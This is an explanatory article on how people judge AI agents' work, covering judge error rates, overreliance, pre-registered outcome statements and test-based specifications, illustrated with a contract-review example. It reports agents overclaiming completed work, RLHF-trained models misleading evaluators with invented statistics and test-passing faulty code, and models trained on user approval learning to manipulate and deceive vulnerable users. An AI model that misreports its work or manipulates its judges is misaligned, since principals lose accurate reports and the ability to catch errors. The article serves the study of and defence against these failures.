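# How to Judge Whether AI Work Met Its Goals: Protocols Against Bias and Misrepresentation

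## What goes wrong when people judge AI work, and how accuracy is measured

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They write software, search the web, fill in forms and read large numbers of documents. People who give an agent a task must then decide whether the result is what they wanted. This is hard because people usually delegate to avoid doing the work themselves, so they have no answer of their own to compare the result with. Researchers in human–computer interaction, software engineering and AI safety have measured how often people decide wrongly. To help them, researchers have proposed evaluation protocols, which are fixed procedures that specify what a judge sees, when and in what order, and how the judge records the verdict.

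Suppose a company asks an agent to review 40 supplier contracts and flag every risky clause. The company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that the AI works for and that decides whether the work succeeded. The agent delivers a spreadsheet of 23 flagged clauses, each with a contract number and a reason, and a one-page report stating that it read all 40 contracts and found the remaining clauses to be standard. An in-house lawyer, acting as the judge, reads the report, looks up a few of the flags and tells the company that it can rely on the review. In small jobs the principal and the judge are the same person, and in large ones the judge may be a hired reviewer or another AI model.

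### Two sources of error

The lawyer can misjudge the work because of fluent prose, a good experience with the same agent last month, or fatigue. The lawyer can also go wrong by checking only what the agent flagged. The task was to flag every relevant clause, and finding that all 23 flags are sound doesn't show whether the agent missed any.

The verdict can also be wrong if the lawyer sees only the agent's report. For example, nine of the 40 files might be scanned images that the agent could not read, yet it still reports reviewing all 40. Even a fair-minded judge who saw only that report would accept the review. Agents do sometimes overclaim, which means reporting work or success, whether or not they intend to mislead, that is contradicted by the transcript of their actions, tool calls and the results.

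In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The two sources need different remedies. Hiding the agent's name from the lawyer may remove a prejudice, but it does not correct a false count of contracts. Opening the contract files and the agent's transcript would expose the false count. However, a tired or trusting judge can also misread raw evidence, which is material that the AI did not summarise or interpret, such as the files themselves.

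### Counting the errors

Showing that a verdict was wrong requires comparing it with ground truth, the best independent determination of whether the work met the goal. For the contracts, two senior lawyers might establish it by reading all 40 without a time limit and settling their differences. Ground truth of this quality is expensive, so principals do without it in daily work and researchers build it only for experiments. Programming studies often use a large set of tests instead.

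A judge's verdict can differ from ground truth in two ways. The judge can accept work that did not meet its goal (false acceptance) or reject work that did (false rejection). These mistakes have different consequences. If the lawyer wrongly rejects the contract review, the company pays for a second reading, but if the lawyer wrongly accepts it, the company may agree to a clause it would have refused.

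Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both mistakes with 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw short functions together with an assertion, a line of code written by a language model that states something that should be true of the function's output. Half of the assertions were correct. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, a false rejection rate of about 26%, and 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, a false acceptance rate of 51%. Experience with programming, Python or language models did not predict who did better.

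What a principal most wants to know is something else again: of the work that the judge accepted, how much is good? Let *b* be the share of delivered work that is good, *s* the chance that the judge accepts a good piece, and *f* the chance that the judge accepts a bad piece, which is the rate of false acceptance. Out of everything delivered, the judge accepts a fraction *bs* that is good and a fraction (1 − *b*)*f* that is bad. Hence

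share of accepted work that is good = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 70 of 100 contract reviews are good (*b* = 0.7), a judge who accepts 90% of the good ones (*s* = 0.9) and half of the bad ones (*f* = 0.5) accepts 63 good reviews and 15 bad ones. About 81% of the accepted reviews are then good. If a better protocol lowers *f* to 0.2, the judge accepts only 6 bad reviews, and the share rises to 63 out of 69, or about 91%. Raising *s* instead helps far less in this example, since a judge who accepted every good review and still half of the bad ones would reach only 82%.

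Writing the same formula in terms of odds shows why. The odds that an accepted piece is good equal *b*/(1 − *b*) multiplied by *s*/*f*. The first factor describes the agent and the second describes the judge. When *s* equals *f*, the judge accepts good and bad work equally often, so the accepted work is no better than the delivered work, however long the judge spent on it. The agent matters just as much. For the judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, 94% of accepted work is good if the agent is right nine times in ten, and 55% if it is right four times in ten. A principal who hears only that most accepted work turned out well cannot tell whether the judge or the agent was responsible.

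The programmers' rates make an instructive case. With *s* = 0.739, *f* = 0.51 and *b* = 0.7, about 77% of what they accepted would be good, against 70% with no judge at all. Yet only 66% of their verdicts would be right, while somebody who accepted everything unread would be right 70% of the time. A single figure for "accuracy" can therefore hide both what a judge contributes and what the judge costs, and studies that give the two error rates separately are more useful. (The calculation assumes that people would keep the same rates when bad work is rarer than it was in the experiment. They may well become less alert.)

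### An experiment with silent defects

Assertions are a single line long, and the programmers knew that judging them was the whole task. Work with an agent is less structured. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study designed to reproduce such work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function to a written list of requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over, and the researchers told them at the start that these checks covered only basic functionality.

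The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, so the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, so the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. For instance, one function added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, and saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second.

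The visible defects barely tested participants' judgment, because failing checks exposed each one and nobody could move on until the checks passed. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) and handed over a faulty function in the other 43. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of twelve people caught the missing refunds, but only one of twelve noticed that a function for merging overlapping class times also merged back-to-back classes.

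Participants did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so idleness does not explain the misses. In 23 cases the extra check was generic, either rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 cases they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of these 35, they had output that revealed the defect on the screen and did not see what it meant. These five cases are pure judge error, because the evidence was raw and true.

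In the contract review, looking up ten of the 23 flags is a generic check that will go well even if the agent skipped nine files. A reviewer could instead search all 40 contracts for the words "automatic renewal" and compare the hits with the list of flags. This check can fail, because the search may find clauses the agent missed.

Participants resolved 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to check beyond the minimum, but more of their checks were relevant to the task, and they interpreted the results better. They may have learned from seeing their earlier failures, though practice would explain the improvement equally well. A visible failure may sharpen attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. Those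 11 cases came from only six participants, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

The 39% figure is a poor guide to other settings because it depends as much on the six bugs the researchers planted as on the people checking for them. The functions were short, the participants were between 19 and 35 years old, and some of them remarked that the stakes felt low. Participants also had to submit something in every task, so the study did not measure how often people wrongly reject good work. It is still good evidence for the narrower claim that silent defects get past people who are visibly busy checking.

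### Confidence, speed, agreement and satisfaction

Principals seldom have ground truth, so they rely on signs of accuracy that are easier to collect. They ask how sure the judge is, note how quickly the review went, or get a second opinion.

Confidence would be a useful sign if judges were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. About 80% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge holds with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a judge who is right half the time and knows it is well calibrated, but it would at least help the principal decide which verdicts are worth paying to check again. Participants' confidence in *Looks Fine to Me* was no help with this. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 on the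 class-times task, where one person in twelve caught the defect, and 3.83 on a task where half of them caught it. Kaufman and Murali also found that average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not the programmer was right.

They also found that an explanation can raise confidence without helping. Some programmers saw a plain-English comment beside the assertion, but these comments did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

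Speed is harder to interpret, because review times alone can't show whether a faster protocol has removed wasted effort or the part of the review in which people find problems. Programmers who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the corresponding times were 5.8 and 10.8 minutes, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

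Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran into this problem with an interface they designed. It broke a finished task down into its requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the relevant screenshot. Twelve participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, with the new interface and with the old one. Those who spotted a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Accuracy went from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not count as a meaningful change. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. With so few participants, all of these estimates are imprecise. A plausible cause is that the marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green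 tick. Such ticks seem likely to encourage overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the judge alone would have done better.

Raters can agree perfectly while sharing the same misconception, as *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out. Two lawyers who both trust the agent's count of 40 contracts will agree whether or not it is right. Researchers who label data routinely report how far their raters agree, often using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected from chance, but this doesn't detect a shared mistake. In the assertion experiment, one function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for it kept duplicates from the first list and so failed on some valid results, yet only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed. For another function, just 18% recognised a correct assertion as correct.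 Each assertion had only about 14 judges on average, so the percentages are rough, but a company that sent either of these to three reviewers and took the majority view would very likely have got the wrong answer.

Satisfaction is the weakest of these signs, because a reader can be pleased with a report at first and worse off for it later. Developers also train models on satisfaction, which is mostly not true of the other signs.

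### Does training on human approval make the judge's task harder?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to finish training a language model. People rate the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well. If raters tend to approve wrong answers that sound right, this training rewards the model for sounding right. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating after such training, but empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more frequent in a simulated marketplace.

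*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for about a year the main evidence that this harms human judges. It compared models before and after RLHF on two kinds of task. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators then had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Ground truth came from readers without a time limit in the reading task, and from a full set of tests for each problem in the programming task.

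Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised how often people approved of their work by between 6 and 14 percentage points. False acceptance on the reading questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Later writers often call this an increase of "24.1%", but it is 24.1 percentage points. In a second version of the reading experiment, which used a reward model trained on general chat preferences, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In programming it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, or 18.3 points. With *b* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.9, the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% would cut the good share of accepted work from 84% to 76%. The evaluators were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model's arguments cited invented statistics, and its faulty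 programs tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues presented all this as a by-product of a standard training procedure. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reporting what they regard as major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward only how an argument sounded, not whether the answer was correct. The model in training received a passage cut so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, which left persuasion as almost its only way to earn reward. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

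The reviewers then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. The effect disappeared, with reward and correctness now rising together, and the model eventually answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, while the original had stayed near chance. However, the reviewers did not repeat the part with human evaluators. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, correctness fell back to about chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return, so the bugs alone may not explain the first result. The original team stands by its claim, replying that a reward model without the passage represents a hurried human who cannot check a long text, and that truncation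 is common in practice.

The claim about ordinary RLHF has lost most of its support, so the 24 and 18 points are not a sound estimate of what normal training does. It is less clear whether the programming result holds, because its flaws were milder and the reviewers did not rerun it. The measurements of how people judged the answers are still valid as measurements. Evaluators who were paid more for correct verdicts accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training that in effect rewarded persuasion, and 65% after it.

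The general danger also remains, and Chandna and colleagues say outright that they do not question it. Carroll had earlier helped to document it in a different setting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models directly on user approval, such as a thumbs up, and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. The users were simulated, so the work shows what such training can teach a model, but not how often it would work on real people. A principal therefore has a reason to distrust old measurements of *f*. For example, a lawyer who caught most of one agent's bad contract reviews may catch far fewer from an agent trained on lawyers' approval.

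## Writing down the intended outcome before seeing the result

Before an agent starts work, its principal usually has only a rough idea of what a good result is. The company with 40 supplier contracts wants to know about "risky" clauses, but it may not have decided whether a price-review clause is risky, or whether it prefers a partial list this week or a complete one next month. If it leaves these points open, the lawyer will settle them while looking at the finished spreadsheet, and may well do so in a way that makes the spreadsheet look successful. A simple safeguard is to write down and date the intended outcome before anybody sees the result.

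### How criteria bend toward a result

Suppose the lawyer was mainly worried about contracts that renew automatically. The spreadsheet flags only two of those, but it also flags an alarming limit on one supplier's liability that nobody at the company knew about. The lawyer gives liability more weight because that clause is there to assess, while any renewal clauses the agent missed are not. Renewals begin to look like a side issue that the company could track with a calendar. A week later, the lawyer remembers having wanted a liability review all along. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after the fact. Closer reading would not have prevented this, because the lawyer didn't misread any clauses.

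Some arithmetic shows why the shift leads to false acceptance. Say that bad work has a 20% chance of looking good on any one criterion. A judge who fixes one criterion in advance then accepts 20% of bad work (*f* = 0.2). A judge who picks the criterion afterwards, from *k* plausible ones, can accept bad work whenever it looks good on at least one of them. If the criteria are independent, the chance of that is

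1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*

which comes to 67% for five criteria. Good work gains much less from this freedom, because most of it would have passed anyway. With *s* = 0.9 on a single criterion and 70% of delivered work good, the share of accepted work that is good falls from 91% to 78%. Real criteria overlap, so the true loss is smaller.

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, reported this kind of shift in simulated hiring. Participants assessed a male or female candidate for police chief who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. They saw much the same strengths and weaknesses in men and women with the same description, but rated a quality as more important when a male candidate had it. In a further experiment, evaluators committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidate's gender, and the discrimination disappeared.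 This suggests that the bias came from shifting criteria, because committing to criteria would not have stopped evaluators from misjudging the women's abilities.

The original samples were small, and the bias did not replicate in a larger study. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues repeated the police-chief study in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), with a much larger sample and with Uhlmann on the team. Male evaluators favoured the female candidates, especially after the researchers had made them feel objective. Female evaluators showed some bias against women, but this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the women, the reverse of the original pattern. The new study did not repeat the commitment experiment, so the finding that matters most to a principal still rests on one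 small experiment from 2005.

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, a dissertation (Ebersole, 2019), provides better evidence for commitment. In its last experiment, people with an opinion on whether home care or day care is better for children read about studies that compared the two, either by assigning children at random or by matching similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found. Participants who did not have to commit rejected the method whose result contradicted their opinion. Among those who committed first, prior opinion did not predict how they rated the evidence, and they changed their minds more.

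When Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data, they could separate what people believed from what they hoped, because some participants thought home care was better but used day care or planned to. Participants' ratings followed their beliefs. Parents, who had more at stake, were as prone to this as people who only expected to have children. Expectations may therefore bias even a judge who has no stake in the result. A lawyer who expects an AI agent to succeed, but doesn't care whether it does, could change the criteria as much as a lawyer who wants it to succeed. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments was judging an AI's work.

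### What the statement should contain

Scientists already write documents of this kind, called pre-analysis plans. *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments on politics and governance, explains that researchers use them to set out a study's design and analysis before they analyse any data. They generally register the plan on a third party's website, which makes it hard to change the text or the date later unnoticed. A principal can get much of the same protection by emailing the statement to a colleague who has no part in the decision.

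For the contract review, the company might write the following on the day before the agent starts.

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We want to decide by 31 March which of our 40 supplier contracts to renegotiate before they renew. |
| Required results | The agent reads all 40 contracts in full. It lists every clause that renews a contract automatically, lets the supplier raise prices without our consent, or limits the supplier's liability to less than one year's fees. It gives the contract and page number for each, and lists separately any file that it could not read. |
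| Unacceptable side effects | The agent changes or moves a contract file, contacts a supplier, or sends contract text outside our systems. |
| Evidence that counts | The contract files, the agent's transcript, and a lawyer's own reading of eight contracts, which the lawyer draws at random after delivery. The agent's report tells us where to look but proves nothing. |
| Threshold for acceptance | We accept the review if the agent could not read at most three files and listed them, the transcript shows that it read the full text of all the others, the lawyer finds no missed clause of the three kinds in the eight contracts, and no unacceptable side effect has occurred. |
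| Who decides | The head of procurement decides, after reading the lawyer's written findings. The manager who chose the agent takes no part. |

The purpose helps a judge decide cases that the other parts don't cover. If the agent overlooks a clause in a contract that expired last year, the judge can tell from the purpose that this hardly matters. It also guards against overrating work that is impressive but beside the point, which AI has made easy to produce. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected such a gap, because people take on extra tasks that AI makes easy. For instance, a researcher might have AI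 build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. A judge who sees the dashboard before considering the purpose can easily come to think it was important.

The required results should include anything a judge might not notice was missing, which is why the company lists three kinds of clause and asks for a list of unread files. Side effects need their own line because they rarely show in the delivered work. For example, a spreadsheet looks the same whether or not the agent emailed a supplier to ask about a clause.

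How strict the threshold should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *c* be the loss from accepting a bad review, *r* the loss from rejecting a good one, and *p* the probability that the review is good. Accepting costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average and rejecting costs *pr*, so the company should accept only if

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *r*)

If a missed clause would cost a company €45,000 and a needless second reading €5,000, the company should accept the AI's work only when it is more than 90% sure that no clause was missed. It knows these costs at least roughly before the work arrives, so it can set the threshold then. If it waits until afterwards, it may choose a threshold low enough for the confidence it already has.

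If the agent skips the nine scanned files but reports reading all 40, a lawyer following the statement will check the transcript and find no text from those nine. The review then fails, no matter how valuable the liability clause is. The company can still use the 23 flags, but it now knows they come from 31 contracts.

A principal may also learn from a result that the statement was wrong. Perhaps liability matters more than renewals, and nobody had thought about it. Such criteria drift is sometimes an improvement, and the company can allow for it by adding a dated amendment that gives the reason, then recording the verdict under both versions. If the work passes only under the amended version, anyone who relies on the verdict can see that and ask whether the reason is good.

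### What registration did to results in science

Medical researchers have stated their intended outcomes in advance on a large scale. Investigators who run a clinical trial usually measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If they choose the main, or primary, outcome after seeing the data, they can choose whichever one favours the treatment. Since 2000, they have been able to register a trial publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov and declare its primary outcome there.

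*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

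Tougher comparisons don't explain the change. The share of trials with a placebo group was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%), so later trials had not shifted to testing drugs against effective treatments instead. Commercial influence doesn't explain it either, since companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials and would presumably have wanted good results. But 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials would have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

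However, the study compares two periods, and registration was not the only thing that changed between them. Kaplan and Irvin discuss the possibility that fewer effective heart drugs were reaching the trial stage. Also, "prior" registration here means registration before publication, not necessarily before anyone had seen data. According to the start dates in their list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so those investigators must have registered after the project had begun.

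Psychology has a stricter arrangement, the Registered Report. Before researchers collect data, a journal reviews the question and methods and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of that gap must come from the promise to publish, because journals otherwise tend to reject null results. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier ideas.

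Positive findings should fall if registration removes bias, but the fall does not measure whether judgments became more accurate. Let *b* now be the share of treatments that work, *s* the chance that a trial finds a benefit if the treatment works, and *f* the chance that it finds one if the treatment doesn't. The share of trials with a positive result is then *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*. If 10% of the heart treatments worked in both periods and *s* was 0.8, the drop from 57% to 8% would mean that *f* fell from about 54% to almost nothing, a large gain in accuracy. If *f* was instead 5% in both periods and *s* was still 0.8, the same drop would mean that the share of treatments that work fell from 69% to 4%, and that individual trials became no more accurate. Both cases are extreme, and the truth probably lies between them. The 12 trials that found a benefit on another measure make the first case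 more plausible, but we would have to know which drugs work to settle the question.

A company that introduces written statements of the intended outcome faces the same ambiguity. If its judges used to accept 90% of agents' work and now accept 70%, they may be catching more bad work or rejecting more good work, or the agents may be worse.

### When nobody compares the expectation with a measurement

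Writing down an expectation does not by itself correct it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks. They worked on large public software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether to allow AI on that task.

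On average, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, and nothing in their daily work would have shown them this. Suppose a programmer forecasts that a task will take 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, then finishes in 55 minutes using AI. AI seems to have saved five minutes, but the task might have taken only 46 minutes by hand, and nobody did it that way to find out. The slowdown appeared only when the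 researchers compared many tasks done with AI to many done without it.

In other experiments by Ebersole, everyone had access to a measurement. People predicted their own performance on a hard anagram task, some before doing it and some afterwards. Those who predicted beforehand were further from the actual result and revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. The effect was strongest among those who directly tested their prediction. Together, the two studies fit the view that a recorded expectation corrects a belief only when someone compares it with an independent measurement. METR's trial can't prove this alone, because every programmer made forecasts, which left no comparison group.

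The slowdown result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

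METR also considers these estimates unreliable, because programmers' expectations determined which tasks it could measure. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. As a result, the tasks with the largest expected gains were missing. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

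*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where programmers had recorded a forecast of a substantial gain from AI, against 6% overall. The missing tasks affect these figures too, but the figures suggest that programmers had some idea of where AI would help.

People who know about such a measurement may also become more cautious. In METR's later survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. METR leans toward thinking that they knew about the 2025 result and adjusted their estimates toward the truth, though they may have overadjusted or may do different work. By contrast, seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could look at public output from two of them and is confident that both overstated their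 gains.

The same limit applies to work done by an agent. Participants missed most of the silent coding defects described earlier, even though they all had the requirements in writing. Somebody else had written those requirements, and people might adhere more closely to requirements they wrote themselves. But whoever writes the requirement to subtract refunds, someone still has to run the function on a refund and check the total to catch the defect.

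In the contract review, the line on evidence therefore matters more than the line on purpose, and nobody with a stake in the result should choose what gets measured. If the manager who bought the agent picks the eight contracts for the lawyer to read, they may leave out the old, badly scanned ones as unrepresentative. The company can prevent that by listing all 40 contracts in the statement and letting the lawyer draw from the full list.

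## Turning the intended outcome into tests and checklists

Under the company's statement, the agent must list every clause that renews a contract automatically. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether that includes a clause extending a contract by one month while the parties negotiate. Before the company can compare the agent's work with the statement, it has to settle such cases with rules that anyone judging the work would apply the same way.

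Programmers have the same difficulty when they ask a language model for code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list (1, 2, 3, 2, 4), this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives (1, 2, 3, 4), or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives (1, 3, 4). A model typically writes code for the first reading, whatever the user had in mind. Lahiri proposes intent formalisation, or translating an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. The same idea applies to work that only a person can check.

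The simplest specification is an example, which pairs an input with the expected output. A pass-or-fail criterion, such as "no number appears twice in the result", covers more cases. A weighted rubric lists several criteria and gives each a number of points. It suits work such as an essay or a legal memo, which can be good in some respects and poor in others.

### Asking about the cases that divide the candidates

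Few people can think of every useful example before seeing any results. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system in which a language model proposes the examples and the user only judges them. It works in six steps.

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. The model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with an output.
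3. The system runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the output is right.
5. If the user says yes, the system discards the programs that fail the test. If the user says no, it discards the programs that pass. The user can also answer that the input makes no sense, and then it discards nothing.
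6. After a fixed number of questions, it shows the remaining programs and the tests that the user approved.

To choose a question in step 4, the system counts the programs that pass a test and those that fail it, and divides the smaller number by the larger. An even split scores 1 and removes half of those programs whatever the user answers. A test on which all the programs agree scores 0, because the answer could not separate them. A question with a high score can still eliminate no programs. In one case, 8 programs passed a test, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the test had the top score of 8/11, or 0.73. But the input was an empty list, for which the function had no defined answer.

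Lahiri illustrates the method with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. In the first test, the expected output for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) is (2, 3), and the user agrees. In the second, the expected output for (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3) is (2, 2). The user rejects this because each shared element should appear only once, and the system discards the programs that keep duplicates. The user has settled a point that the request left open, without having thought of it beforehand or read any code.

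Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 programmers. Lahiri describes them all as professional developers, but nine came from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, one of them correct. Participants could run the code and had to say which program, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five programs. Another first asked participants to mark two tests as pass or fail, and a third showed them the same inputs and asked them to write the expected outputs. The last two assistants then discarded the programs that conflicted with the answers.

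| | No questions | Mark tests pass or fail | Write expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Marking tests roughly doubled the share of correct judgments, a statistically significant difference. Writing outputs also raised the share, but not significantly, and the differences in time and confidence were not significant either. Participants were as confident after writing outputs as after marking tests, although they were right less often.

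Some participants wrote the wrong output. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list (1, 2, 4, 6) the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply it themselves wrote 3. After a mistake like this, the system discards every correct program and leaves only wrong ones to choose from. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a question they are unsure about.

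Marking a proposed answer is easier, but it encourages overreliance. If the model had proposed 3 in that task, some participants might have approved it, just as Kaufman and Murali's programmers approved many incorrect assertions. A single concrete output may be easier to reject than a general rule that implies it. In another of the TiCoder tasks, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who marked them said so. But only about five people did, and neither experiment directly compared examples with general rules.

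The 84% also rests on only about 15 judgments, and participants who answered the questions correctly then chose from three or four programs instead of five. Guessing can't explain a rise from 40% to 84%, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from better judgment and how much from an easier choice. The researchers had also picked tests that each exposed at least one faulty program, and a model might not be able to choose such tests without help.

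A larger simulation gives an upper limit on the benefit, because a computer answered every question perfectly. On 427 beginners' Python problems, the first program from GPT-4-32k was right 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. On a second set of 164 problems, the model was right 70% of the time when the request included all of a problem's tests, and 76% of the time when the system instead ran one well-chosen test and discarded the programs that failed. Newer models follow instructions better, but a principal should still run the tests after giving them to the agent.

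The company could use the method on its contracts. An AI model could apply several readings of "renews automatically" to a few old contracts and pick out the clauses where the readings give different results. The lawyer would rule on those clauses, and the rulings would become part of the statement.

### Passing the test and missing the goal

The shared-elements task also shows how a specification can be incomplete. Lahiri discusses one that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list meets both conditions. A computer could prove that this program satisfies the specification, even though the program never finds a shared element. The specification also needed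 to require that every element found in both lists appear in the result.

The company would make the same mistake if it required only that each flagged clause exist, appear on the page listed and belong to one of the three kinds. An empty spreadsheet would pass that test, so the company's statement also requires a lawyer to read eight contracts in full.

Lahiri proposes measuring two properties of a specification. It is sound if it accepts all correct results (*s* = 1) and complete if it rejects all incorrect ones (*f* = 0), where *s* and *f* are the rates used earlier for judges. To estimate completeness, one alters a correct result in various ways and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects.

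For the lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4), the correct result is (2, 3). Suppose we try six wrong results. The original Dafny specification rejects (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 3) but accepts (2), (3) and the empty list. It rejects half of the wrong results, so *f* is 50% for this sample. The corrected version rejects all six. The quality of the estimate depends on which errors we choose, and Lahiri stresses that they should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

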